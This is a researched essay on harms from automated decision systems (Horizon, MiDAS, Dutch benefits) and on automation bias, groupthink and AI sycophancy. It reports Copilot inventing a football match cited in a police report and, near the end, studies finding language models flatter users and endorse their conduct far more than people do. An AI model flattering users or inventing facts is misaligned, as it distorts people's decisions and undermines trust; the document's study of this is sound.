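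Some people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about the faults. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* quotes Williams's conclusion that senior and more junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors, and could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster noticing. But helpline staff often told subpostmasters who phoned about a puzzling shortfall that nobody else was having trouble, and the subpostmasters had no way to find the others who were.

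In an internal report of August 2010, a Post Office manager explained why the company should be wary of an independent review of Horizon. It would have to disclose the review in court, and if it seemed to doubt its own system, it would have to pause all its criminal prosecutions. The company therefore had a reason not to investigate. By then the convictions had become evidence that Horizon worked, since courts kept accepting Horizon evidence. In 2013 a barrister told the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for it had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence, but it did not tell the people it had already convicted.

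The law made all this easier. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not (*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, 2022). A subpostmaster could in theory supply such evidence, but the fault records belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Until 2000, section 69 of a 1984 Act had required prosecutors to show that the computer was operating properly. The Post Office had argued for dropping that requirement, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, and it began prosecuting people on Horizon evidence in the year the change took effect.

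The presumption also has the same denominator problem as Patriot's friendly-fire rate. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one account out of 50,000. Horizon would be right 99.998% of the time, and a court could sensibly call it reliable, but it would still produce about 12 false shortfalls a year. Investigators would see all 12, because they look only at the accounts with money missing. A court therefore needs to know what share of the shortfalls are false.

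The presumption is still in place despite the scandal. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed a clause in the House of Lords that would abolish it and let defendants test computer evidence. In Parallel Parliament's record of that day, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, complained that the "absurdity" was to stay in place for now. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, had said work was under way to bring the matter to its "logical conclusion". That could mean abolition, but it does not commit the government to it.

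Williams's first volume covered the human impact and compensation. He left his full findings on who knew what, and on how the Post Office ran its prosecutions, for later. In mid-2026 the inquiry told participants not to expect them before September, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), and the police are waiting for them before recommending any charges. Compensation has moved faster, with more than 14,000 claimants having received about £1,731 million and 87% of claims settled by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. A 2024 Act quashed most of the remaining convictions.

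The case for blaming the software is stronger for Horizon than for Robodebt, because without Horizon's faults there would have been no missing money to explain. But banks and shops routinely deal with false shortfalls as bookkeeping problems. Horizon's shortfalls led to prison sentences only because of the Post Office's investigators and lawyers, and a rule that favoured them.

### MiDAS and the 93% error rate

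In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to search for fraudulent claims. The aims were efficiency, less fraud and more revenue (University of Michigan, 2024). The agency cut about a third of its staff around the same time. Government Technology reported that for the next 22 months MiDAS "robo-adjudicated" cases going back as far as 2007, with no human backup. It compared claimants' reports with their employers' and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two differed. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. The system treated a missing reply as an admission of fraud, and the penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest.

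Some of the mismatches were trivial. Northern Express (2025) describes a woman named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer had reported what she actually earned each week. MiDAS classified the discrepancy as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

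The most often quoted figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, covers only cases that the computer decided alone. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency re-examined 22,427 of the computer-only cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). It then began reviewing about 28,000 others in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of those and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

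Across both groups, the agency had reversed about 75% of the fraud findings it had reviewed by then. Applying the 93% to every flagged case would give nearly 50,000 false accusations, well above the roughly 40,000 that University of Michigan researchers report. People also cite a figure of 92%, which comes from a state auditor's finding that only 8% of the fraud findings that people *appealed* were upheld (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives both numbers). People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so that figure is a weaker guide to the error rate among the rest. None of these figures covers ordinary claims that MiDAS never flagged, or fraud that it missed.

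The gap between 93% and 47.5% suggests that involving staff helped a good deal, though the cases that reached staff may have been different to begin with. But staff involvement did not reliably prevent errors, since nearly half of the fraud findings with some human input were also wrong. In 72% of these reversed findings, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a smaller-scale version of Robodebt's mistake, and staff had apparently accepted it.

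The agency ended the automatic findings in August 2015. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that by August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state later agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. MiDAS came closest of the three to causing the harm by itself, since for 22 months it generated the accusations, decided the cases and set the penalties. But people had decided that a wage mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire were enough to prove fraud.

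In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials still made the decisions. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error, and having a foreign nationality raised the score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the riskiest applications went to an official who was not told why the model had picked them. The authority could demand a whole year's benefit back for a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The demands were severe because of how officials and courts read the law, and they could have read it just as harshly without a computer. The model mostly determined who would face this treatment, and it picked foreigners more often.

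### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away supporters. Three weeks earlier the city's Safety Advisory Group, in which local agencies advise on the safety of sports events, had recommended keeping them out. The group relied mainly on West Midlands Police, who pointed to violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police also cited a match against West Ham on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain.

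There was no such match, and West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the error had not come from AI, and said so again on 6 January 2026. Six days later he wrote to tell them it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on language models. The MPs concluded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that he had not misled them on purpose. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and people in the force knew about it by 6 January but had not told him. The committee also thought he had shown little curiosity about a question it had already asked him.

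The made-up match got most of the headlines, but it was one of eight inaccuracies that Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found in the report. He listed them in a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). For instance, the police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke that the person thrown into the water, a canal, was a Maccabi fan. The police also wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, but the figure in their own notes was about 2,000, and the Dutch said it was 1,200.

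Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the habit of seeking out and believing evidence for what one already thinks. Nearly all the errors made the away fans look more dangerous, a pattern that carelessness alone would not produce. He found no sign of antisemitism or malice. He also found that some of the material had never gone through the force's intelligence staff, whose job included validating it, and that the commander in charge of intelligence had played no part in the report. The officer who had spoken to the Dutch police had thrown away his handwritten notes and kept only an email based on them.

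It is hard to tell how much Copilot contributed to the ban. Cooke traced only the West Ham match to it, and that match could not have caused the original ban because the report containing it came after the group's decision of 16 October. But the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, including some in a letter that a police commander sent to the group on 10 October, six days before the decision. The police were already leaning towards a ban before that letter. They had briefed the group on 7 October and recommended on 8 October that it review whether away fans should attend. The group's chair then asked for a clearer rationale, and the commander's letter was the reply.

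Copilot seems to have helped the police justify a ban, though it probably did not give them the idea. This use of a chatbot may be more common than cases where one invents an event, such as the football match. An officer in a hurry to support a recommendation can get a suitable paragraph from a chatbot in seconds, whereas an honest search through the Dutch reports might have weakened the case. It is not known whether the wording of the query invited the answer the police wanted. If it did, sycophancy is part of the explanation. The advisory group did not press the police, although journalists found many of the problems in November simply by asking the Dutch police.

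In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. Guildford had by then left the force. The staff member allegedly got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The others face questions about accuracy, oversight or balance. The IOPC stressed that its notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. It also said that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but the group had made its first decision eight days earlier, so the report could have informed the group only when it reconsidered the question.

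### Marking veterans' contracts for cancellation

Early in 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, wanted to cancel contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. One of the team's engineers, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program to send the text of each contract to an OpenAI language model and used it to ask whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that Veterans Affairs could do without it. Lavingia had no background in health care or government. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025.

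The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages. The model's instructions were to keep contracts that directly supported patient care and to mark work that the department's own staff could do. But it had no information about what those staff did or how busy they were, so its judgements about that work were guesses. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

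The program marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any. Lavingia agreed that there had been mistakes, and said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply act on its output.

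The program chose which contracts staff had to defend. If the department's account is right, a person still decided every cancellation, so the program was a decision-support system in the ordinary sense. It is unclear whether the program changed the outcome, because the administration was determined to cut contracts anyway and officials working without it might have made the same choices, or worse ones. The department could have tested this by giving some reviewers the list and others a random set of unmarked contracts, then comparing what they cancelled, but there is no sign that it tried. Nobody seems to have stopped the list either when the program gave more than a thousand unrelated contracts the same price, an error that anyone could have seen by sorting the column.

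## Do people accept machine advice too readily?

Since the 1990s, psychologists and political scientists have given people advice that is sometimes wrong and recorded what they do with it, a kind of test the Department of Veterans Affairs apparently did not run. The results vary widely. In one experiment people followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, and in another they changed their minds two times out of three when a robot disagreed with them at random. Part of the difference seems to come from how easily people could check the advice.

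### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that a person rejects. Researchers need to measure both, because two people can accept advice equally often but make very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose a system gives two analysts the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Anna accepts the 80 right ones and rejects the rest. Ben accepts 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, so his over-reliance is 80% and his under-reliance is 20%. Both accept 80 recommendations, but Anna makes no mistakes, while Ben makes 32 by accepting 16 wrong recommendations and rejecting 16 right ones.

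Researchers call it an error of commission when someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when someone misses something because the machine did not flag it. Omissions are harder to study because researchers need a comparison group without the software to find out what people would have noticed on their own.

A high rate of over-reliance can result from reasonable behaviour. If a system is right 95% of the time, a person alone is right 60% of the time, and nobody can check individual answers, the person does best by accepting every answer. Over-reliance is then 100%, because the person accepts all the wrong answers too. Whether people accept advice "too readily" therefore depends on what they knew about the adviser and what they could have checked.

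### The flight simulator experiment

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the work, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the instruments were always right.

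The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Since both groups had the same instruments and events, the aid must have caused most of the omissions. It also gave six wrong instructions, each of which the instruments contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these on average, or 65%, even though they guessed that the aid's instructions were right only 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%.

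Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the gap between the groups should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid also got more right overall, 88.67 events out of 100 against 83.68, because it helped them with the many events it handled correctly. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on which events are missed, since an airline would not accept one missed engine fire in return for five more radio calls made on time.

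The students could have checked every instruction by looking at another part of the screen, but this took their attention away from the joystick task, which never stopped. People who are able to check advice may still not do it if they have something else to do at the same time, as officials and soldiers usually do.

### Identifying aircraft, with and without military training

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, a task closer to what a junior air-defence operator does. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers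 decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts come closer to trusting it the right amount.

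The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks because, as with Anna and Ben, it counts good and bad changes together. People in the middle may have corrected more of their mistakes as well as making more new ones. The study also had few real experts: only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got both questions about AI fully right. A less prominent result supports the theory better. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that fixed a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

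Participants changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. They preferred the AI only when told the adviser was still in training.

Kahn and colleagues, who cited the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for over-reliance in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background and a few other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, whereas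 the comparison group did so at nearly the same rate for both.

This is encouraging for armed forces, but it is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped. However, in their analysis, being at West Point predicted whether a person would follow wrong advice, and a person's AI background did not. The academy's selection of students or its general training in decision making could explain that. The timing could also matter, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it three years later, when chatbots' mistakes were common knowledge. Kahn and colleagues doubt that the delay made much difference.

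The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%, which would mean that the cadets were just as prone to algorithm aversion. These figures seem flawed. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds. The paper's total is close to that, at 1,592, so it apparently includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If so, anyone who had the correct answer, received correct advice and kept their answer was counted as rejecting the advice.

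This problem does not undermine the cadets' advantage over the public when the advice was wrong, and that advantage may be larger than it appears. Wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer, and the cadets probably had it more often, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public.

### When nobody can check the advice

People followed advice far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which kind it was, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.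 The robot said it could be wrong, and in fact it agreed or disagreed at random.

In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answers in 58.3% of the cases where a robot disagreed with them. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy after the robot disagreed was 53.8%. In an online version with 423 people, participants reversed their answers in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and people changed their answers 65.1% of the time even when the disagreement appeared only in a text box.

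Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people tend strongly to trust unreliable AI. The experiments do show that participants trusted a machine without any evidence that it was good at the task. In the online version, they rated the robot's ability above their own. But given that belief, changing an answer was fairly sensible, because participants could no longer see the image, were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and weren't told how the robot had done in earlier rounds. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have trusted a confident stranger just as much. Holbrook and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce how armed forces identify targets.

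People do not describe themselves as this trusting. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which a robot or a person gave advice on military moral dilemmas, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot reported following it blindly. Some of this difference may be real, since people could reasonably trust a machine to recognise an image but not to weigh lives. People may also be poor judges of what influenced them, so a questionnaire would not be enough to show an armed force whether its officers rely too much on a system. The force should also plant wrong advice and count how often officers follow it.

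### Advice that fits a stereotype

Two political scientists, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In the first of their three Dutch experiments, published in 2023, 605 participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. People may therefore rely too much on advice in general. If so, replacing an expert with software would not make this problem worse.

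The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It resembles the confirmation bias that Cooke found in the West Midlands Police report on Maccabi fans.

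Selective adherence could make human review harmful even when the software treats everyone alike. In a hypothetical case, a program checks equal numbers of benefit claims from a majority and a minority group, and wrongly flags 100 in each. Officials find it easier to believe the accusations against the minority, so they clear 60 of the majority claimants but only 30 of the minority, leaving 40 majority and 70 minority claimants falsely accused. The review reduces the total number of errors but introduces discrimination that was not in the program.

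The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may always have been more careful than other people, or the earlier result may have been a fluke. Repeating the experiment with officials in a country without a recent scandal would help decide between these explanations.

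### Why better systems can have less noticeable errors

Suppose a ministry can choose between two systems for summarising intelligence reports. The weaker one gets 200 of every 1,000 summaries wrong. Staff see mistakes often, so they stay alert and catch 70% of them, leaving 60 undetected. The better one gets only 50 of every 1,000 wrong. Staff rarely see a mistake and catch only 30%, leaving 35 undetected.

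The ministry should probably buy the better system, even though each of its errors is more than twice as likely to get past the staff. With these numbers, it would be the better choice even if the staff stopped checking altogether, because 50 undetected errors are fewer than 60. People who worry about automation bias sometimes overlook that a falling catch rate is a bad sign only if it outweighs the gain in accuracy.

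The answer could change if the remaining errors were more harmful. Thirty-five errors would do more harm in total than 60 if each were, on average, more than about 1.7 times as harmful. That could easily happen in intelligence work if a system handled routine reports well but failed on unusual ones, such as those warning of a surprise attack. The ministry could also overestimate its safeguards. If it assumed that staff still caught 70% of errors, it would expect 15 undetected errors in 1,000 summaries instead of 35, and might drop another check it still needed.

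The catch rates here are made up, but there is evidence that reliable systems make people less watchful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The results from Skitka's students partly match the example. Those with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce, but still got more events right in total.

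### Do people and AI do better together?

Governments often justify keeping a human in the loop by saying that a person and a machine will correct each other's mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a normal curve, that would lift an average person above about 74% of those working without AI. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

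The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

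This would mean that human oversight works best where the human needs the least help. Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's explanation or its degree of confidence, made no significant difference on average. Dividing the work between the person and the AI might help more, but only three experiments assigned parts of the task to each in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In over 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Combinations did better at creating something, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. Even on creative tasks, though, their average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone was small and could have been chance.

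The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them used AI much weaker than today's. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, giving a person the final say should lower accuracy in more decisions. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a military case where this has already happened. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe take-off and pilots who correct it are more likely to crash.

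A navy can check its rule against a great many launches, but a foreign ministry that uses AI to judge whether a neighbour is about to attack gets very few chances to find out whether the AI or its officials judge better. It therefore cannot easily tell whether its case is more like the hotel reviews or the birds. Even where the AI is clearly more accurate, a government may have legal or democratic reasons to want an official to decide. Officials should then know roughly how much accuracy is lost by that choice.

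### Loss of skill

Most of these experiments last an hour or two at most, so they cannot show what happens to people who work with AI for months. Some of the best evidence on longer use comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the clinics or patients at random, so changes in workload or in the kind of patient could explain some of the drop.

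People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment for Anthropic in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming tool, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who let it write the code.

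Neither study involved officials or soldiers, but the Army's experience with Patriot crews, whose skills weakened after years of narrow training, suggests that the same can happen in the military. In the invented defence ministry, junior analysts learn to read satellite photographs partly by counting lorries. If software counts the lorries, the ministry may save time for ten years and then find that it has no senior analysts who can tell when the count is wrong. The catch rate of 30% in the earlier example would then fall. And if an enemy disabled the software, the ministry could no longer go back to doing the work by hand.

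Some skills can be lost without harm, such as quick long division, which few officials can still do. The skills worth protecting are those that staff need to check the system or do its work when it fails. An organisation can preserve them by having staff do some of the work unaided, but this reduces the time saved, which is usually why the organisation bought the software.

### From one person to an organisation

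These experiments were very different from decision making in a military headquarters. The West Point cadets were about 23 years old on average and had never commanded a unit in war. They took a survey of about 12 minutes for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. No enemy was trying to deceive them, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Experienced commanders might be more sceptical of a machine than cadets are, or more trusting after seeing it work many times. There is also too little research on how officials use AI. *Public administration meets artificial intelligence* describes as under-investigated the biases that arise when officials work with algorithms, and proposes a research programme on the subject.

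A bigger limitation is that nearly all the experiments test one person at a time. One of the few exceptions is a second flight simulator experiment in Skitka's report, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the instruments. Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all the crews, students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. However, the second student also had multiplication problems to do, and with only 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

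An organisation can do better than a pair of students if it gives the second person a separate source of information, as the American warning centres did in 1979, but it can also do worse than any of its members. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Staff would then act on wrong advice because their superiors had told them to, and testing their individual judgement would not reveal the problem. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this through laboratory experiments with whole teams.

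## Does AI advice make groups agree too soon?

Governments put important decisions to committees partly because several people should catch mistakes that one person would miss. This works only if members voice their doubts and do not all depend on the same information. AI could weaken both conditions, since a model may reinforce the chair's view or give every member the same flawed summary. By the time chatbots became popular, psychologists had been arguing for fifty years about why groups agree too soon, and what to expect from AI depends partly on which explanation is right.

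### Janis's model and the Bay of Pigs

Irving Janis set out his theory of groupthink in 1972 and revised it in 1982. The main condition is cohesion, meaning that members like one another and value belonging to the group. Janis thought cohesion did harm only when the group was also badly organised or under stress. A badly organised group is cut off from outside opinion, has a leader who announces a preference early, lacks a settled procedure for comparing options, or consists of people from similar backgrounds. Stress can come from an outside threat, a recent failure, a very hard decision or a moral dilemma.

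Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and never doubt that their cause is moral. They explain away warnings and think of their opponents as weak, stupid or evil. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who keep troubling information from the rest.

The group then decides badly in predictable ways. It considers few options and does not think hard about its aims. It neglects the risks of the option it prefers and never reconsiders the ones it rejected. It gathers little information, favours evidence that supports its choice and makes no backup plan.

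Janis's best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had approved the plan after weeks of meetings. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, had opposed it in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for that. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had taken Schlesinger aside and told him to stop pushing his objections because the president had made up his mind. The planners assumed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the Escambray mountains, which were about 80 miles away across swamps.

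Much the same group did better in the Cuban missile crisis eighteen months later. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings, brought in outside experts and had subgroups work out competing plans. Janis similarly advised other leaders to withhold their own views at first, set separate groups to work on the same problem, and appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority.

### Was it really groupthink?

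Janis mostly chose decisions that he already knew had ended badly, then looked for symptoms of groupthink in them. This is a weak test, because an adviser's silence looks like self-censorship to someone who knows the decision failed, even if it would have looked like agreement had the decision succeeded. In a better test, researchers would choose decisions without knowing how they turned out, and would include groups that showed every symptom but got lucky.

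Laboratory support is thin too. Researchers published fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998, and these gave little support to the role of cohesion, which is central to the theory. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams whose leaders pushed their own view proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts than teams with open-minded leaders, but cohesion made no clear difference. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated historical accounts of government decisions and found that faulty procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and stress did not. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller complained in 1993 that groupthink had become so popular that people overlooked other reasons why groups decide badly, such as politics.

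The Bay of Pigs failure has rival explanations. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998, using newly released records, that Kennedy was thinking mainly about politics. He had inherited the plan from President Eisenhower and would have looked weak on communism if he cancelled it. Kennedy also had poor information. CIA planners had concluded in November 1960 that such a landing could not succeed without the American military, but there is no sign that they told him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the plan had a "fair" chance of success. The officer responsible for that wording later said he meant odds of about three to one against.

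A group that argued freely might still have approved the invasion, because it would not have heard the most important doubts. Schlesinger's silence is good evidence of pressure to agree, but the "fair chance" is a case of uncertainty absorption, which needs a different remedy. Software that encouraged people to speak up would have helped Schlesinger, but it could not have shown Kennedy what the CIA had left out without access to the planners' files.

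### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that the agencies had suffered from a "collective presumption" that Iraq had a growing weapons programme. It said "group think" led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof and play down contrary evidence. The agencies had procedures for challenging such assumptions but did not use them. The committee also described "layering", in which analysts based new assessments on earlier ones without carrying forward the earlier doubts.

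The political scientist Robert Jervis objected that Janis's theory was about small groups who meet face to face, whereas the Iraq assessments involved many people in several agencies. Some of the agencies disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. Jervis thought that analysts had drawn a plausible conclusion from Iraq's past behaviour but were too confident in it.

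He seems to be right about the term. In the Iraq case, agreement seems to have come more from organisations sharing an assumption and some of their sources than from people being afraid to speak in a meeting. For example, much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted lying. His interviews produced about a hundred separate reports. AI could make this kind of premature agreement more likely even in an organisation whose members argue constantly.

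### Models that agree with their users

A language model can also behave like an adviser who agrees with the boss. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on 11,587 questions and statements about personal conduct. They report that the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did, though this seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models apparently about 87%.

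The test also included 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human figure for siding with the writer is 0% by design, although some individual readers presumably did take the writer's side. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model that either flattered them or did not. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or fix the situation. In another experiment, the effect was about the same whether participants thought the advice came from a person or from AI, but stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective. An official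 who regards software as neutral may therefore be more easily swayed by its flattery than one who expects it to be biased. Participants also rated the flattering answers higher, so a ministry that lets staff choose between models by trying them out could easily end up with the more flattering one.

The study's findings about quarrels with friends may not apply to assessments of a foreign navy, and the models it tested included GPT-4o, which is now old. Anthropic, quoted on Willison's weblog (2026), reported sycophancy in only 9% of conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic judged its own models with its own automatic classifier and used a different measure from the study in *Science*, so the figures do not show how much models have improved. They do suggest that sycophancy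 varies a good deal by subject, so the rate for intelligence work may not resemble any of these.

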